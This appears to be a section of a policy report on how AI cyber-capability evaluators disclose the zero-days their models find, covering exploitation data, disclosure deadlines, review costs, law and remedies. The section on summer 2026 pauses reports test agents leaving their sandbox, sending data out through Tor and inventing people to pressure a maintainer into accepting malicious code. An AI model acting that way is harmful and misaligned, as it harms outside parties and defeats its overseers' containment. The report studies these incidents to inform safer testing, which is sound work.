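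### What attackers do after publication

Attackers use few of the flaws that become public, so publishing one without a patch is less risky than it would be if they used most of them right away. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) looked at flaws disclosed and exploited between January 2025 and August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or about one in 431.

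The number of exploited flaws still grew. Google counted 141 in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, an increase of about two-thirds in the monthly average. Exploited zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. Google's researchers think most of the overall growth came from known flaws, possibly because attackers now use language models to study patches and announcements. That explanation supports Project Zero's reason for dropping its patch buffer, but the researchers present it as a possibility, not something they observed.

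VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) draws on a wider range of sources and counted 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in those six months. That was 1.4 per cent of the number of flaws published in the same period, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023. The two percentages measure different things, because VulnCheck's 495 include flaws that became public years earlier. But both were well below what many people feared when models began finding flaws in bulk. The number of flaws that attackers used within a month of publication stayed at roughly 200 per half-year, even as publications rose.

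Flaws found by AI have so far been no more likely than others to attract attacks. VulnCheck linked 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. Of the 126 published flaws it traced to Anthropic, attackers had used one, in the publishing software Ghost. VulnCheck concluded that AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today". That fairly describes the first half of 2026, but many of these flaws had been public for only a few months. In VulnCheck's data, about 30 per cent of newly exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, so the 1.3 per cent figure will probably rise.

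The flaws AI finds also appear to be more useful to attackers. Help Net Security reports that half of the AI-found flaws Google identified would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google says this is largely because research programmes tend to aim the tools at sensitive systems. An evaluator testing a browser or an operating system does the same, so an average across all published software will understate the danger of the flaws the evaluator finds.

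An AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let an attacker run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more followed within a week. They stole data and installed malicious software. The flaw was unusually attractive to attackers because companies use these products to give staff and suppliers access to their internal systems. An evaluator that finds something similar should assume that defenders will have only days to respond after publication, whatever the overall percentage.

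These results favour deadlines, because they suggest that publishing an ordinary flaw seldom leads to an attack. But they don't show whether publishing one without a patch is safe, because neither Google's 0.23 per cent nor VulnCheck's 1.4 per cent separates flaws that had a patch on publication from flaws that had none. A flaw without a patch is more useful to an attacker, because every user is exposed.

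### What data would decide

The disagreement over a 30-day deadline is about three numbers, all for vendors that would patch on day 90 without the threat of publication. The first, *p*, is the chance that attackers find and use a flaw between day 30 and day 90 while it is secret. The second, *q*, is the chance that they use it in those 60 days if an evaluator publishes it on day 30 without a patch. The third, *s*, is the share of these vendors that would patch by day 30 to avoid publication.

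Without the deadline, every flaw carries the risk *p*. With it, the flaws that vendors patch in time carry no such risk, and the rest, a share of 1 − *s*, carry the risk *q*. If an attack does the same damage either way, the deadline is better when (1 − *s*)*q* is smaller than *p*, which means:

*s* > 1 − *p*/*q*

If attackers are ten times as likely to use a published flaw as a secret one, the deadline has to speed up more than 90 per cent of slow vendors to be worthwhile. If they are only twice as likely, it has to speed up more than half. AI models could raise or lower that share, because they make it easier for attackers both to find a secret flaw, which raises *p*, and to turn a published description into an attack, which raises *q*.

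Evidence on *s* should arrive soon. As Project Zero's deadline falls from 90 days to 60 and then to 30, anyone can compare how quickly the same vendors patch under each deadline. Anthropic's change in January 2027 will offer a second comparison, but only if the company starts to publish on time. A randomized trial would give better evidence. An evaluator with hundreds of moderate flaws to report could randomly assign half of them a 30-day deadline and half a 60-day one, since nobody knows which is safer.

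The most useful figure for estimating *p* would be how often separate evaluators report the same flaw. Gold Eagle already removes duplicates from the AI-generated reports it receives, so it could publish how many there are, which models found them, and how many days apart, without revealing any details of the flaws. Developers could also run two models on the same code and compare the results. Neither method would measure what attackers find, but a high overlap between rival models would be strong evidence that attackers with similar models find many of the same flaws.

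Google and VulnCheck are best placed to estimate *q*, by separating flaws that had a patch on the day they became public from those that did not. Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a flaw as an exploited zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was public, so its total can include flaws that a finder published at a deadline as well as flaws that attackers found themselves. Reporting the two groups separately would show how much harm deadlines do.

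Only governments have the equivalent figure for the flaws they keep secret. For each year, the US government could publish how many of the flaws it kept later became public through someone else, and how long that took, without naming any products.

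## Whether these burdens deter testing

Some evaluators might test only on old flaws to avoid negotiating with a browser vendor or guarding a live exploit chain, and then nobody would learn what the models they test can do against software that people use. But a handling burden counts as a deterrent only if an evaluator could test on live targets and decides not to, or does less of it, because of what it would have to do with the results. The burden isn't what deters a university group whose model can't break into a current browser, or an institute that uses old flaws because they give a cleaner measurement.

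The burden of handling findings deters an evaluator from testing live targets if it would switch to them once someone else offered to handle every finding properly, for free. An evaluator that would still refuse because it thinks nobody should create such exploits is not deterred by the burden.

### What the handling costs

Anthropic, which calls human review "the rate limiting step" in its programme, has published the best figures on staffing. The six outside firms it has engaged reviewed 6,376 findings in the year to 2 November 2026, or about 17 a day. Nobody has published how long each review takes, but if a skilled tester needs one day, that is about 29 years of work for one person. About 28,000 more candidates had neither gone through this review nor gone straight to maintainers. At the same average pace, the firms would need more than four years to review them, although the firms have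 probably sped up and many of the candidates will turn out to be duplicates.

The review takes time, but it catches many errors. By late May, Anthropic had review results for 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Of these, 1,587 were real vulnerabilities, but only 1,094 were actually high or critical. Without the review, maintainers could have received 658 urgent reports that were wrong or exaggerated.

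This is a poor guide to how much work a capability test creates, however, because Anthropic was scanning more than 1,000 open-source projects to make them safer. An evaluator that only wants to measure a model finds far fewer flaws. Lee and colleagues found two zero-days in roughly 2,000 runs. The CyberGym team reported 34, most of which came from a deliberate search. Even if each flaw took a week to validate, report and follow up, that would be two weeks of work for the first group and about eight months for the second. Either amount would be negligible for a large developer, but eight months would certainly strain a university group with two doctoral students.

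Secure storage costs roughly the same for one exploit as for fifty, because either way it needs isolated machines, an access list and someone to check that exploits are deleted. Developers and government institutes already need most of this to protect unreleased models, so the extra cost falls mainly on academic groups. No developer has published its spending on secure exploit storage.

Much of the work created by a large number of reports falls on vendors and maintainers. In May, Anthropic said the model's more serious findings took an average of two weeks each to fix, and an evaluator loses goodwill if it sends reports faster than maintainers can deal with them. A good relationship can also save the evaluator work. Anthropic credits Mozilla with helping it work out which test cases were worth submitting.

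Keeping a vendor's flaws secret can also damage the evaluator's credibility. Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch, that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic refused to release details. Anthropic couldn't have released many of those details without exposing users to attack. An evaluator that uses only old flaws can publish everything and avoid this kind of criticism.

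The burden of government interest depends on who the evaluator is. A private US developer can mostly stay out of the equities process by telling the vendor first. A government institute has less control over who else in the government hears about a flaw. This burden is hard to measure because a government that asked an evaluator for an exploit would be unlikely to announce the request.

### Legal exposure

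The legal risk depends largely on whose computer the model attacks. The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and lets some victims sue. An evaluator that attacks a browser installed on its own machine is accessing its own computer, so the Act is not much of an obstacle. The Act matters much more if the software runs only on the vendor's servers, as many business applications do, or if an agent escapes the test environment.

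Since 2022 the US Justice Department has had a policy of not charging people for good-faith security research, meaning research that aims to find or fix a flaw and is designed to avoid harm. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or prevent a vendor from suing, and the department can withdraw it. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who illegally use AI to break into computers or damage them. Cohen, the chief legal officer of HackerOne, writes in *What You Need to Know About the New AI Executive Order* that it will matter whether the enforcement guidance includes clear safe harbours, which protect people from legal action if they follow stated rules. HackerOne runs disclosure programmes and benefits when researchers feel safe. Even so, evaluators have reason to want that clarity, because if an agent escapes from a test and breaks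 into someone else's server, it will look to the victim like a criminal attack.

Copyright law adds another risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks that control access to copyrighted works, including software on a device they own. An exemption allows it for good-faith security research, but the exemption expires every three years unless the government renews it. According to *Policy Pulse*, petitions to renew it for 2027 to 2030 were due on 24 August 2026. The exemption covers bypassing a lock, but not giving others a tool made to do so. An evaluator that wants to share its test set-up may therefore face more legal risk than one that keeps it private.

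Many closed-source licences also forbid reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions from the version customers receive. A vendor can sue over a breach even if nobody has committed a crime. Open-source licences let anyone read, change and test the code, and there is rarely a digital lock to bypass. Permission therefore matters much more for closed-source software.

The rules differ between the United States, Britain and the European Union:

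| | United States | Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main law on unauthorised access | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Computer Misuse Act 1990 | National laws that follow a 2013 directive |
| Protection for good-faith research | Justice Department policy and a temporary copyright exemption | The 1990 Act as passed contains no specific defence | Varies by country |
| Licence terms against reverse engineering | Courts have enforced some of them | Can't stop a lawful user from observing and testing how the program works, but can restrict most decompiling | Similar to Britain, but a 2021 court ruling also lets lawful buyers decompile a program to correct errors |

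Decompiling, which turns a finished program back into something close to its source code, is a common way to study closed-source software. The right to observe and test a program therefore helps less than it first appears to.

A British evaluator that attacks its own copy of a program faces little legal risk under the Computer Misuse Act. It needs to be more careful when it passes on a working exploit, because the Act also makes it an offence to supply one believing that someone is likely to use it in a crime. Sending the exploit to the vendor should be safe, but posting it publicly online is harder to defend.

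In the EU, an evaluator's protection depends on the country. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023, but only if they report the flaw to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and don't publish it without the centre's consent. An evaluator with a fixed disclosure deadline may be unable to promise to wait for that consent. Latvia's consultation on a safe harbour closed on 28 August 2026. An EU regulation that began to apply on 18 August lets judicial authorities order service providers in other member states to preserve or hand over electronic evidence. *Policy Pulse* warns that a flaw report sent across a border could end up in a criminal case, and that the regulation creates no safe harbour for researchers.

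Evaluators who test on their own machines are probably more likely to need some of a lawyer's time than to be prosecuted. They evidently judge the risk differently from one another, since Anthropic requires authorisation before it examines closed-source software and OpenAI does not. Anthropic's requirement limits its testing, but the company doesn't say whether it follows legal advice or is a courtesy to vendors.

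### Evidence from tests in 2026

Developers of the strongest models tested them on live targets in 2026 and published the results, which is strong evidence against the claim that these burdens deter testing. Anthropic did so with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI with GPT-5.5 and Astra. Irregular built a set of challenges on current products. Handling the findings was a heavy burden, especially for Anthropic, but it was still finding and reporting flaws in the autumn.

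These developers had unusually good reasons to accept these burdens, though. They sell security products, and a list of flaws in well-known software is good publicity. OpenAI also needs evidence of zero-day exploits to apply its own "Critical" rating. A government institute gains less from such findings, and an academic group can't pay six security firms to check its work. Any evaluator deterred from running a test would have published nothing about it, so published tests are bound to understate deterrence.

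The ethics sections of academic papers are a better place to look, because researchers often explain their choice of targets there. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a study of how far agents get when the evaluator doesn't let them give up early, used only V8 flaws that already had patches. The researchers did not release their exploits, and they note that such methods can help attackers as well as defenders. *ExploitGym* also includes only patched flaws, and its stated reason is similar: the dataset then poses no immediate risk. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in the rules that business software is supposed to enforce, uses only publicly disclosed flaws with available fixes. The researchers released a proof of concept for every flaw, which would have been reckless if the flaws were unpatched.

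*Stopping Is Not the Limit* and *ExploitGym* point to harm or misuse, while *Discovery or Memorization?* gives no reason for its choice. Neither explanation mentions a lack of staff to report zero-days or fear of a lawsuit. The two kinds of reason overlap, since evaluators have to handle zero-days carefully because they can hurt people. But having someone else take over the reporting would not remove the risk that the researchers describe.

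Testing on known flaws doesn't always spare researchers the work of handling exploits either. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a system that writes exploits for published flaws in web applications whose public advisories lacked a complete exploit. The researchers say they did not use it to look for new flaws, but they still sent every exploit it generated to the maintainers. *P2Patch* (2026) tested automatic repairs of already reported flaws and found some attacks that still worked on maintained projects. The researchers kept the code for these attacks secret until the projects shipped a fix. Two of the projects they tested had been dormant for more than two years, so the researchers could only send them a notice that might go unread.

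At least one academic group accepted the full burden. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* used real flaws that the researchers had reported privately and that were not yet public. They published anonymised results but withheld the target names, exploit instructions, patches and run records, and they acknowledge that this limits others' ability to repeat the work. Researchers who need others to check their results might well avoid live targets for this reason. This is probably the most plausible way that secrecy deters academic testing.

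There is little direct evidence from the institutes on whether these burdens deter testing. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must retrieve hidden data, and from multi-step simulated attacks. UK AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and prepared tasks like these make it easier to compare models over several years, so its use of them doesn't imply that it was avoiding disclosure work.

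UK AISI has also had models attack something closer to a live target, a staging copy of its own research platform. During a two-week sprint, several models searched the platform for mistakes and found a previously unknown one in its cloud set-up that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI needed nobody's permission to test the platform, and its own engineers could fix the mistake. AISI says it wanted to see what a capable model could do in a defended cloud environment and to reduce its own risk. Avoiding outside vendors may have been convenient, but AISI doesn't give it as a reason.

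CAISI did test another organisation's current product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and built the exploit chain described earlier. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that CAISI and OpenAI already had a voluntary agreement, that CAISI reported the attacks immediately and that OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day. CAISI was evidently willing to handle a working exploit on those terms, but they were unusually easy because one company was responsible for both the model and the product and had asked for the test.

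UK AISI, CAISI, METR, Irregular and academic groups don't appear to have said publicly that they gave up live targets because of the work involved in handling the results. The work may still have deterred some of them, since evaluators rarely publicly describe tests they decided against. But anyone who claims that deterrence is widespread is relying on a plausible guess.

There is better evidence that the burden of handling findings influences what evaluators look for. When Anthropic began searching open-source projects for zero-days, it concentrated on memory corruption, where a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Anthropic explains that these flaws are relatively easy to validate because they often cause a crash, whereas a program with a logic error keeps running. At first its own researchers checked each flaw and wrote the patches by hand, then brought in outsiders as findings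 increased. The focus on memory corruption is partly a matter of measurement, since an evaluator can't score a finding it can't confirm. Still, the effort of checking results clearly narrowed the search, even at a well-funded company.

### Other reasons to use old flaws

Many evaluators would choose known flaws even if zero-days were easy to report. ExploitBench, for instance, grades some steps by running the model's code on both the vulnerable and fixed versions of V8 and comparing the results, which wouldn't work for a zero-day because it has no fixed version. Lee and Brumley also froze all the software the test depends on so that other researchers can rebuild it years later. A live browser changes with each update, so two models tested a month apart may face different defences. The researchers left V8's normal protections on, which gave them much of the realism of a live target without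 an unknown flaw.

Until recently, testing most models against a current browser would also have achieved little. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) tested Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the contractor Pattern Labs and concluded that the model lacked the skills to help much in a real attack. Such a model would probably have produced many false alarms on a live target, so the scarcity of live tests in early 2025 is almost no evidence either way about deterrence.

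Access to stronger models is still uneven. Lee and Brumley could include Mythos Preview only because they had a collaboration agreement with Anthropic. The public models they tested almost never got as far as running their own code. In the spring of 2026, a group without such an agreement therefore had little chance of producing a browser exploit chain, whatever it thought about disclosure. Access is widening as stronger models go on sale.

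Long tests are also expensive, and it takes skill to get the best out of a model. AISI has found that agents do better with more computing, and that evaluators need large computing budgets to see what recent models can do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release testing had revealed, by building better tools around them. An evaluator with a small budget may sensibly spend it on repeated runs against prepared targets rather than one long attempt on a live target.

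### The pauses of summer 2026

Escaped agents have interrupted testing more visibly than any disclosure duty has. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents attacking a simulated network had taken unauthorised action on the real internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent had invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI had also interrupted its cyber tests in early July.

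These pauses don't support the deterrence claim. UK AISI's agents were attacking a simulation, and OpenAI's were working on *ExploitGym*'s old flaws, so neither evaluator had chosen a live target. Both had to stop because their agents took unauthorised actions. An evaluator needs containment whatever software it tests, and a browser and an operating system can run on a machine with no internet connection. If anything, the incidents suggest that a disconnected live target is safer than a simulated network with internet access.

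UK AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for a test, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen. By 28 September it was publishing results from a new test of Astra, again in simulations. On 1 October AISI reported further security changes and said there was more to do. Some evaluators may test less until they can put similar controls in place. That would be a lasting effect of the incidents, and a shared service for reporting flaws would not prevent it.

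### Which remedies would help

Shared triage would reduce the staff burden the most. A central team could confirm findings, remove duplicates and deal with maintainers for many evaluators. Gold Eagle already does some of this for the US government. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that will help maintainers sort through reports, and supports Akrites, another joint effort to fix flaws. In November, Anthropic lowered its published total of reports, partly because many duplicated its other findings. Several evaluators searching the same projects with similar models would send many more duplicates.

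For an academic group that finds five zero-days, a good triage service would come close to the free offer imagined at the start. But it would also put many unpatched flaws in one place, which makes storage more dangerous and may attract more interest from governments. Evaluators would worry less about a service run by a non-profit that publicly promises to pass everything to vendors than about one run by an agency that partners with intelligence services.

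Legal safe harbours would help most with closed-source software and online services, where evaluators face the most legal risk. The United States could write the Justice Department's policy into law and make the copyright exemption permanent. Britain could add a research defence to the Computer Misuse Act. Cohen also wants companies that share flaws through the federal clearinghouse to get protection comparable to what they get for sharing threat information.

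Existing protections are generally written for researchers who decide what to attack. They fit poorly when an agent breaks into a company the evaluator had never heard of. A new safe harbour could cover an evaluator that contained the agent with reasonable care, stopped the test promptly and told the victim. It should not cover an evaluator that ignored an alert and let the test continue, because evaluators would then have less reason to monitor their agents.

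An agreement with the vendor before the test can reduce several burdens. It gives the evaluator permission, settles what the vendor wants to receive and names a contact who will respond. The ChatGPT Agent test shows how quickly this can work. Agreement is harder to get for an exploit chain that spans two vendors' products, since both vendors have to agree. A vendor may also ask for silence in return for permission, so the evaluator should insist on a publication date in the agreement. The evaluator could also offer to leave the product's name out of the capability results until that date, a small concession that gives a nervous vendor a reason to sign.

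Funding for maintainers would help evaluators less directly, by making it more likely that a maintainer can deal with their reports. When Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, it committed up to $100 million in usage credits for Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced another $35 million in credits for groups that patch open-source software or automate the work. About 97 per cent of the total is credit for using Anthropic's own models. Credits can pay for a draft patch, but not for the two weeks a volunteer may need to take off work to test it. The $4 million would come to less than $6,000 each if it were shared equally among the 680 projects that had received reports by November.

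None of these measures gives a small group a safe place to keep an exploit. A national institute could let outside researchers run live-target tests on its isolated machines and take away only the scores and the reports for vendors, much as some statistical offices let researchers analyse confidential records on site. The researchers would need a written promise that the institute will report every flaw to the affected vendor and won't pass any exploit to an intelligence agency.
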